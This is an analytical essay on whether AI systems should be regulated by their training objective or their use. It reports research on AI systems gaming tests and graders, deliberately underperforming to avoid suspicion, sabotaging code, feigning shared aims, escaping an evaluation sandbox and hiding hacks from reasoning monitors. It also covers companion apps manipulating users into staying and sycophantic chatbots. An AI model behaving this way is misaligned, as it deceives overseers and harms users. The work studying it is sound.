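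When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models in the same way, the company's software rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks. The AI Act, which classifies systems by use, would probably treat these tasks similarly, since it lists systems intended to influence voting but not those that write sales pitches. There are good reasons to worry more about elections, but the same training could teach a model to mislead people in much the same way in sales and on social media.

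### Companion apps at the moment of leaving

Besides approval, a chatbot can maximise engagement. Companion apps often earn more when people stay longer or return, and most text-only ones fall outside the AI Act's high-risk list. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) collected 200 replies to goodbye messages from each of six companion apps and counted those that used tactics such as guilt, neediness or a hint of something worth staying for.

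| App | Manipulative replies | Advertising | Paid extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31.0% | No | Yes |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

The average for the first five was 37.4 per cent. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, is also a companion app, so apps with the same broad use behaved very differently. The business model explains only part of the pattern, because Chai carried advertising and had a lower rate than Replika. The replies came from the real apps, but GPT-4o wrote the users' side of each conversation and the researchers supplied the goodbyes.

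De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. When the chatbot replied with an ordinary farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra engagement, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

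An extra minute and a half is a small harm, but it is a clear case of engagement rising without any gain in enjoyment. Competition may not remove the tactic, because in another experiment the promise of one more thing did not make people more likely to say they would quit the app, though needy and coercive farewells did.

Evidence about longer use is mixed. A four-week randomised trial by Fang and colleagues, which *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises, found no significant difference between the types of chatbot use people were assigned. Those who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but lonely people may use chatbots more. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI companions relieved loneliness.

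### What flattery does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides the most thorough evidence that sycophancy affects judgement. The researchers first compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often. In disputes where an online community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, the models still took that person's side 51 per cent of the time.

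The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more candid one. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial models do. People who talked to it felt about 25 per cent more strongly that they were in the right, and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people also trusted the sycophantic replies more and were more inclined to use the chatbot again. A company that selected models by user approval or expected return visits would therefore have chosen the sycophantic chatbot, even though it made people less willing to repair their relationships.

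These were statements of intention after a single conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those with a neutral one. They did not spend less time with other people, and their emotional wellbeing was no different. The researchers chose topics where flattery could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effect in everyday use may be smaller. In a separate test, 54.6 per cent of people chose the sycophantic chatbot over neutral and challenging ones, mostly because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to.

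Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, give the best reason to doubt that all this distorts decisions. They had 1,500 people make choices about matters such as investments, gifts to strangers and public policy. Their ordinary chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for a user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chatbot. Most of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed had expected the reverse. The advice probably contained useful information, and users probably allowed for the flattery.

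The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann compared flattering advice with no advice, while Cheng and colleagues compared it with more candid advice. Flattering advice could be better than no advice but worse than candid advice. Comparing two chatbots is more useful to a regulator deciding whether objectives matter, and on this comparison the studies partly agree. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more sycophantic, it did less to bring people together, though it still did not drive them apart.

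They also found that users considered the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and that sycophancy had not increased over time across 102 other models. Perhaps people like only a limited amount of flattery. Training on approval would then push a chatbot towards the amount users like best, but no further. That would limit the damage for most people, but would give less protection to those who want a lot of flattery, if the chatbot can recognise them.

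Sycophancy also varies with the subject of the conversation. Anthropic reported it in 9 per cent of conversations in which people asked its chatbot, Claude, for personal guidance, according to figures that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog in May 2026. The rate was 25 per cent for conversations about relationships and 38 per cent for those about spirituality. A regulator would therefore need to know what people were asking Claude as well as how it was trained.

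Some users value support from chatbots. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions of ChatGPT's flattery. About 9 per cent raised serious concerns, such as the endorsement of bad decisions, but one post credited validation from AI with improving a woman's mental health.

### What companies have disclosed

OpenAI has confirmed that users' clicks formed part of the reward in the April 2025 update and that A/B test results influenced the decision to release it. The company denies that it designs ChatGPT to hold people's attention, and says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave "having done what you came for". Its interest in return visits is compatible with that, because people return to useful products. But people also return out of habit or loneliness, and counting visits is no better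 for telling these reasons apart than measuring session length on a feed.

Much less is known about companion apps. De Freitas and colleagues observed the apps' replies and how the apps make money, and inferred an incentive to prolong conversations. They did not see the training data or the reward signals. A clingy farewell message could come from training for engagement, from an instruction to play a devoted partner, or from romantic fiction in the base model's training text. Williams and colleagues cite published accounts showing that companies retrain chatbots on feedback from real users, but these accounts do not establish which objective produced a particular farewell.

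## What does reward hacking by AI agents show about use-based classes?

Coding agents are easier to study than companion apps, because a program usually scores their work and researchers can check separately whether the work is good. When the score and the researchers' findings differ, the cause is often reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats its purpose.

### How a flawed score teaches shortcuts

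Developers train agents by reinforcement learning, as they do chatbots, but on tasks that a computer can mark. The agent reads files, runs commands and submits a result, which an automated grader scores. Training uses only this score, so it rewards a shortcut that exploits a flaw in the grader as much as it rewards honest work.

In the classic example, from 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle in one spot, hitting the same targets over and over, and never finished the race.

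A coding agent can do much the same. Suppose it is asked to fix an online shop's software, which miscalculates delivery charges, and is given three tests, each with an order and its correct charge. The agent could fix the error, or it could write code that recognises those three orders and returns the expected charges, which is called hard-coding. Hard-coding would pass all three tests, but the software would still miscalculate charges for other orders. If the agent can also edit the tests, it can change the expected charges. *Countdown-Code* (2026) recreates this last case in a small test environment where the model can edit both the program and its tests, as many coding agents can in practice.

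A common training method has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the scores. An attempt's *advantage* is the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeds the group's average. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how a behaviour spreads under this method. If the behaviour appears in a fraction π of attempts and has an average advantage of Ā, each batch of training raises its weight in the model by

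Δθ = κη · π · Ā

where κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. The table applies this to an invented group of eight attempts, one of which uses a shortcut that always passes.

| Attempts that pass | Advantage of the shortcut | π × advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The shortcut only | 2.6 | 0.33 |
| The shortcut and four honest attempts | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| All eight | 0 | 0 |

The shortcut spreads fastest on tasks that the agent can't yet do honestly. In the second row, the four honest passes have the same advantage as the shortcut, so training reinforces them no more than the shortcut. In the formula, the objective is only half of the explanation, since π depends on what the model tended to do before this stage of training. Beam's developers predicted changes in behaviour more accurately from both quantities together than from the starting rate alone.

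Developers can repair a flawed score once they know about it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which describes a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reports that agents asked to repair a bug sometimes looked up the published fix. The developers removed leaked solutions from the training environments and restricted access to the network. They then set another agent to search for remaining exploits, and repeated the process until that agent found none. This removes the exploits that one agent can find, though a more capable agent might find others.

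### How often agents cheat

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, published some of the first rates of reward hacking for leading models. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) focuses on o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Instead, it found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed and returned that. It also disabled part of the timing, so the program seemed to run almost instantly.

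On HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks, o3 hacked in 0.7 per cent of runs. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks, it hacked more than 43 times as often, which implies a rate of about 30 per cent. It hacked in every run of one RE-Bench task. METR suggests that o3 hacked more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring program, though those tasks may also have been harder. Both sets test the same general kind of technical work, so a use-based classification would put them in the same class.

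Unlike the CoastRunners agent, which had no concept of a race, o3 could usually describe what its users wanted. When METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the graphics-chip task matched the user's intention, it answered "no" each time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its hacks were acceptable. METR also tried four extra instructions on one task, with 20 runs for each. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to hack in 14 of the 20 runs. METR knows of only one human tester who cheated in a comparable way, although the testers were paid for high scores. They did have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

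In METR's tests, o3 earned no reward for its scores, and they played no part in its training. METR therefore treats the hacking as a habit that o3 learned in training and carried over to similar tasks. Since the instruction was also clear, the hacking is evidence about o3's learned goal, in the terms used earlier.

METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents inside the companies that make them, namely Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. At least 16 per cent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-written summary of METR's findings. That figure can't be compared directly with the 0.7 per cent for o3, because it concerns much longer tasks and leaves out failed runs. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes two of the cases. An OpenAI model ignored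 an instruction to use certain software and then added code to erase the evidence, and an Anthropic agent used a loophole after a programmer had told it not to.

All these rates depend on what the researchers count as hacking. In one of METR's tasks, o3 often tried to read an answer file that didn't exist. METR counted this as hacking because it thought training had probably instilled the habit, but conceded that the attempt was hardly cheating. Each of METR's two detection methods also missed cases that the other caught, so the true rates may be higher.

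The most serious known incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents left a supposedly isolated cybersecurity evaluation and compromised systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face (Brinsa, 2026, *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence*). METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

### From coding shortcuts to sabotage

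In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published evidence that a coding agent that fakes its tests can do much more damage than wasting its user's time. They told a base model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its instructions or by training it on synthetic documents about them. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on some of Anthropic's real coding tasks, where those cheats worked.

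The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing coding tasks, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. It pretended to share its developers' aims while reasoning about different ones, cooperated with malicious users, and tried to sabotage code when working as a programming assistant, including code from the study itself. Ordinary safety training with chat-style questions made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

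MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies that worked:

- stopping the model from cheating in the first place;
- making the safety training more varied;
- telling the model during training that the cheats were acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting.

With the third remedy, inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to other misbehaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that such a prompt narrows the gap between what the developers intend and what they reward. They add that it is only a partial remedy, because later work found that it can still lead to undesirable behaviour elsewhere.

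*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether documents could have the same effect as the prompt. The researchers trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. They then gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that a correct program would fail and a cheat would pass. The documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. Reading that a shortcut is harmless apparently affects a model less than being told directly, during the task, that it may take one.

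These experiments made cheating easy and told the model how to do it, so they can't show how often ordinary training has the same result. *Countdown-Code* notes that researchers don't yet know how far reward hacking itself generalises beyond code. But in a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release tests had not revealed how severely misaligned its models were. It added that reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance.

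Where the training took place matters most for use-based classification. A provider could have kept this model out of the AI Act's high-risk class by limiting it to programming, and an official who read the manual would have found nothing about sabotage. The Act's rules for general-purpose models would not cover a small specialised coding model trained in the same way.

### Models that aim at the grader

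A model can also learn a goal that differs from its objective even when the score rewards the right thing. Højmark and colleagues describe an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. During training, nobody could have told from the agent's behaviour which of the two goals it had learned.

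Another possible learned goal is the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research (a company that tests models for deception and similar behaviour) and OpenAI, call a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Meinke (2026) uses two cases in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* to explain how this differs from reward hacking. The spinning boat hacked its reward without any concept of a grader. A model is seeking reward without hacking it if it avoids hard-coding its tests only because a grader would probably notice. Its code is what the user wanted, but it might write something else if it thought nobody was checking.

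To find out whom a model wants to please, Højmark and colleagues changed what it believed. Asking directly doesn't work well, because a capable model may recognise the question as a test. The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of synthetic documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means, and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

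The researchers did this with versions of o3 saved earlier and later in one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
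| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version had also broken its promise in close to 87 per cent of cases before it saw any documents. The honest behaviour in the third column therefore seems to have depended on the belief that honesty would score well. The documents discussed honesty so much that they may have made both copies more honest, so the difference between the copies is more informative than either rate alone.

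The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests about harmless matters of style, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. Later versions more often followed the grader's preference when it conflicted with that of users or developers. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties and didn't mention the grader, the models' choices changed comparatively little over the run. Reinforcement learning had therefore made o3 more responsive to graders in particular.

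Reward hacking seems to make a model's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with a version trained in reward hacking. Beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points in the ordinary version and 86 in the hacking version.

Some models' outputs state the motive explicitly. In one case from the o3 run, a user asked for an odd number, but a note in the task showed that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model gave an even one. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's report on its Mythos model. The model gained access to the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

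The evidence is limited because the versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested were never on sale and the effect varied from test to test. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or narrow to produce it, or something about OpenAI's tasks may have encouraged it. One failed replication on a different model isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning makes models seek reward.

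### Does variety in training help or hurt?

Højmark and colleagues doubt that more varied training would correct reward-seeking, although it usually corrects a mistaken goal. For example, a model that has learned to run right instead of collecting the coin will eventually lose points if the coin is put in other places. But a model that correctly works out what each grader rewards will score well however varied the tasks are, so training won't penalise its reward-seeking.

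More varied training might even encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, and seeking reward is one of these.

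An earlier and simpler model, *Physics of RL*, shows how this could happen. In each attempt at a task, the agent either relies on a skill specific to that task or engages in reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what the grader will reward and acting on that. The agent gets better at whichever approach it uses more, and it comes to use whichever gets more reward. A trick for sorting databases helps little with designing a web page, but practice in guessing what a grader checks may help with both. Each new kind of task therefore strengthens reward-seeking, while the specific skills have to develop almost separately. In simulations, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still become the main approach if the training included enough different tasks.

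The result holds only if reasoning about the grader raises scores on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as task-specific skills do. The model also assumes that getting better at the task doesn't make an agent better at pleasing its grader, which its author calls unrealistic. A commenter on the post pointed out that arithmetic also helps with many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. A variety of tasks could therefore favour honest general skills just as much.

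Even so, the prediction bears on how laws classify agents. Developers train general-purpose agents on many kinds of task so they can sell them for many uses. If van der Weij and colleagues are right, the agents most likely to seek reward are also the hardest to classify by a list of uses. The prediction doesn't conflict with Anthropic's finding that varied *safety* training helped. That training rewarded good behaviour in more kinds of situation, while the prediction concerns the variety of tasks that a model can pass by satisfying a grader. A company could increase both kinds of variety at once, and nobody has published a measurement of which would have the larger effect.

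### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Developers can also add a penalty for shortcuts to the objective. METR warned in 2025 that this might teach models to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. It recommended fixing the scoring instead, as the developers of MiMo-V2.6 later did.

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give a later example from Google, a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the notes it makes while working on a problem. The run was not part of any model that Google released. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more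 common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen hacks fall from 89 to 80 and thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the model's reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence.

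A regulator who compared the two runs by their written objectives would probably have preferred the one with a penalty for shortcuts, although it produced the model that was harder to supervise. Models may also hide less when nobody penalises their reasoning. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a study in which 72 per cent of hacking episodes came with an explicit rationale. Even in that study, a monitor that relied on such statements would have missed more than a quarter of the episodes.

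### What the use and the objective each leave out

The use of these systems did not predict the harm. Nearly all the cases above involve software or AI research, yet the rate of hacking ranged from under 1 per cent to every run. Use still affects how much harm a hack does, since a faked test in the shop's delivery software overcharges a few customers, while one in the software of an insulin pump could kill someone. That is a good argument for strict checks on what agents produce for dangerous uses. It is a weaker argument for classifying the agent itself by use, because one model may write both programs, and a hiring tool built on that model may inherit behaviour the model learned on coding tasks.

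The written objective was a better guide to this behaviour than the use-based class. Someone who knew that the agent was rewarded for the share of tests passed, and that it could edit the tests, could have guessed that it would learn to edit them. That guess identifies a particular shortcut within the agent's reach, which the general result that almost any proxy is hackable does not.

But the same person could not have predicted the sabotage in Anthropic's study from the reward for passing tests. Inoculation prompting left the scoring alone and changed only what the model read about the cheats, yet the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The two copies of the later o3 had also been through the same reinforcement learning, with the same rewards, before the researchers gave them different documents. A register of objectives would have had identical entries for the two copies, even though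 one broke its promise almost ten times as often as the other.

Any test of a learned goal would also need repeating as training continues. The earlier and later versions of o3 came from a single training run, yet beliefs about the grader affected the later version about five times as much. A regulator who had tested the earlier version and then relied on the description of its objective would have missed most of that change.

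## Which laws already regulate what a system is built to maximise?

Several laws outside the AI Act apply to systems that maximise engagement, but hardly any apply because of what the system maximises. Legislators have mostly relied on things an official can check from outside, such as a feed that never ends, the use of a personal profile, or harm to users. European regulators came closest to challenging an objective in November 2026, when they said TikTok should stop using viewing time to choose videos.

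### Four kinds of trigger

| Trigger | What an official must establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the system's scores reward | A proposed EU ban on recommending content to children solely on engagement signals |
| Design feature | Whether the product has the feature | A proposed EU duty to let users switch off autoplay |
| Data | What the system knows about the user | New York's limits on feeds that draw on a minor's personal data |
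| Effect | What the system does to people, or probably will | The Digital Services Act's duty to assess risks to wellbeing |

These triggers would work differently for the fourteen-year-old watching harmless clips at three in the morning. A rule on design features might remove the endless scroll but leave the ranking by watch time. A rule on data might stop the platform from using the teenager's viewing history, but it could still show whatever holds the average viewer longest. A rule on effects could cover the lost sleep, if somebody can show that the feed causes it. A rule on objectives would apply directly to the ranking formula, but an official would need to know what it contains.

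### What the Digital Services Act requires of feeds

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. Four of its articles matter most here:

- **Article 27** requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, and to explain why some count for more than others.
- **Article 38** requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling.
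- **Article 34** requires the same companies to assess systemic risks every year, including serious harm to physical and mental wellbeing, and to consider how their recommender systems contribute.
- **Article 35** requires them to reduce those risks by reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which can include changing the recommender.

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to regulating what a system maximises, but it only requires disclosure. A platform can comply by telling users that it favours videos they will probably watch for a long time. Article 38 regulates the data a feed uses, so a feed that showed everyone the videos with the longest average viewing time would satisfy it. That feed would still maximise engagement, but without profiling anyone.

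Articles 34 and 35 are broader because they depend on a system's effects. Regulators don't have to find a feed on a list of uses, so a company cannot escape the articles by describing its feed as entertainment. But the company makes the first assessment of its own risks, and both articles apply only to very large services. Smaller platforms that minors can use have a general duty under Article 28 to keep minors safe, unless the company is a small or micro enterprise. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, notes that the Commission needed more than 60 pages of guidelines to explain this duty, including for recommender systems.

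The DSA also sorts services by type, which makes it hard to apply to chatbots. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to come under the strictest DSA duties, and OpenAI had until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The duties attach to ChatGPT's search function, whose 159.1 million EU users are only some of the people who use the chatbot (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). If a user asks whether to leave a partner and ChatGPT flatters them without searching the web, it isn't clear that the DSA's risk duties apply. Supervision over the coming months should settle some of these questions.

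### The findings against TikTok

The Commission opened its DSA proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to *Commission makes preliminary finding*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May. On 6 February 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings on addictive design. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system, and concludes that TikTok had not adequately assessed how they could harm users' wellbeing.

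The Commission also judged TikTok's existing protections ineffective. Users could easily dismiss the screen-time tools, and parents needed time and skill to set up the parental controls. The Commission suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll and other addictive features over time, enforce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. TikTok rejected the assessment as completely false, according to Particle.news' *EU Finds TikTok’s Addictive Design Likely Breaches Digital Services Act*.

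In its findings of 6 November 2026, the Commission argues that the ranking of videos in TikTok's "For You" feed leads people into "rabbit holes", in which watching one video about sadness or body image brings many more like it. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials describe this as the first time EU regulators have directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendation system. The officials chose to study videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. Psychologists, psychiatrists and system designers helped them examine about 20,000 videos, and they drew on TikTok's internal documents. One official said they had not needed the exact algorithm.

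TikTok already tries to break up runs of similar videos, a method it calls dispersion, and lets users tap "not interested". The Commission found that neither does enough. It said this was because the ranking gives viewing time priority over a user's choice to see less of something, according to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' stated preferences, disable viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly.

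This remedy resembles the feed that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences. That feed kept attacks on the other party because readers enjoyed them. A teenager with an eating disorder might likewise ask for weight-loss videos, so a feed based on stated preferences would still need some limit on repetition.

TikTok's own risk assessment shows how hard it is to enforce a rule about effects. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the company's 2025 report, in which TikTok accepts that repeated exposure can harm wellbeing even when each video is allowed. TikTok gave the whole category of "online engagement risks" one set of ratings and concluded that the remaining risk was medium. Its evidence included the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on matters such as suicide. But those removals can't show whether dispersion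 works, because dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules. TikTok also reported how many people used its control tools, which doesn't show whether the tools helped them.

TikTok may hold better evidence. Martin cites Bloomberg's account of an internal review, according to which TikTok kept a control group of about 10 per cent of its users who didn't receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One of them was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. This doesn't establish that the feed caused his death. But outside researchers can't run a comparison of that size, and if TikTok recorded how the two groups fared, its data could answer questions about teenagers that the published experiments on adults leave open.

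All these findings are preliminary. TikTok called the November statements "fundamentally inaccurate", and it can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing before any decision. If the Commission confirms a breach, it could fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The breach would be a failure to assess and reduce risks, so a platform could still legally rank by viewing time if it could show it had the risks under control.

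### The proposed KIDS Act

In autumn 2025, the European Parliament's consumer protection committee called for a ban on engagement-based recommender algorithms for minors, which would directly regulate what those systems maximise, according to Lewis Silkin's *European parliamentary committee pushes for tougher rules* (2025). Parliament adopted a resolution on protecting minors online that November by 483 votes to 82, with 86 abstentions, but such resolutions are not legally binding.

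The Commission's proposal for a KIDS Act, published on 17 September 2026, contains a weaker version of the idea. It would prohibit platforms from relying *solely* on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told Martin and other journalists that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired the rule. The word "solely" could make the rule easy to satisfy. If a platform scored videos by 99 parts predicted watch time and one part predicted survey answer, it would no longer rely only on engagement, but the order of the videos would hardly change. To prevent this, legislators would have to specify how much the other signals must count.

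The rest of the proposal depends mainly on age and design. Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* explains that children under 15 could not open their own accounts on social networks and video platforms with certain risky features, such as recommender systems based on profiling and designs that encourage heavy use. Parents could open a restricted account for a child of 13 or 14, with a limit of one hour a day. Every large platform has at least one of the listed features, so in practice the age limit would apply to all of them, whatever their feeds maximise. It would still apply to a video platform that replaced watch time with a better objective but continued to use profiles.

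The KIDS Act would also cover AI companions and general chatbots. Their providers would have to avoid simulating relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (draft quoted in Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). This would fill a gap in the AI Act, whose high-risk list leaves out text-only companions. The rule would apply whatever the provider's motive, so it would treat a companion that had learned needy behaviour from romantic fiction the same as one trained to get users to return.

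Roeingh asks how a provider could test for a harm that may appear only over time. A test of farewell messages takes minutes, but dependence may take months to develop. The word "likely" lets regulators act before anyone proves harm to a particular child, but they would still need some evidence that a feature tends to create dependence.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices. Like the KIDS Act, it needs the agreement of Parliament and the Council. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

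Unlike the AI Act's list, the Digital Fairness Act would apply to traders in every field. Its Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. A video feed, a language tutor with daily streaks and a companion app could therefore all fall under it. For adults, the article would mainly require traders to provide an accessible and effective way to turn such features off.

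EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes a separate ban on interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers, with a blacklist of specific tricks that the Commission could extend without new legislation. Domínguez de Olazábal's *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) reports that the blacklist has ten entries, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. An AI companion that keeps asking its user to stay after they say goodnight might fall under the entry on repeated attempts, whether or not its developers trained it to prolong conversations.

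Two definitions would make cases about lost time easier to bring. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, explain that continuing to use a service would count as a transactional decision, so a practice could be unfair even if the user never bought anything. They also welcome the draft's recognition that people can be vulnerable because of their circumstances. However, the draft requires the circumstance to be grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement, so ordinary loneliness might not qualify.

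The proposal includes rules on AI agents that act on people's behalf, which could matter for an agent that shops for its user and quietly favours one seller. But because this is consumer law, it would not cover a coding agent that a company buys for its own programmers. The Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover for the most widespread infringements. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

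### Is addictive design a sound legal category?

In a statement on the Digital Fairness Act, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank, argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that the Commission has confused addiction with engagement. It asks whether books and television would also count as addictive if the test is "compulsive" or "excessive" use.

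ITIF's point about diagnosis is correct but doesn't defeat the proposal, because Article 17 depends on how people use a service and doesn't require anyone to have a disorder. The World Health Organization also recognises one form of compulsive software use, gaming disorder. ITIF's objection about cause is stronger, since no published experiment has shown that changing a feed's objective reduces compulsive use.

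The comparison with books shows that the wording is weak because "excessive" needs a standard. Hours alone don't provide one, since a good novel can also keep someone up late. A more defensible standard would be whether people stay longer than they meant to. Researchers can measure that, and De Freitas and colleagues found something close to it when companion apps prolonged conversations without making them more enjoyable. Because an off switch is a mild remedy, the uncertainty about cause weighs less against it than it would against a ban or the KIDS Act's age limit.

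European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil rights groups, has the opposite complaint. EDRi's Domínguez de Olazábal argues that off switches leave users to protect themselves from features that companies have designed and tested to keep them using the product. The Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Of the respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58 per cent wanted these features to be opt-in. Domínguez de Olazábal expects off switches to annoy people until they blame the law, as cookie banners did. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, has the same worry about one of the proposal's rules.

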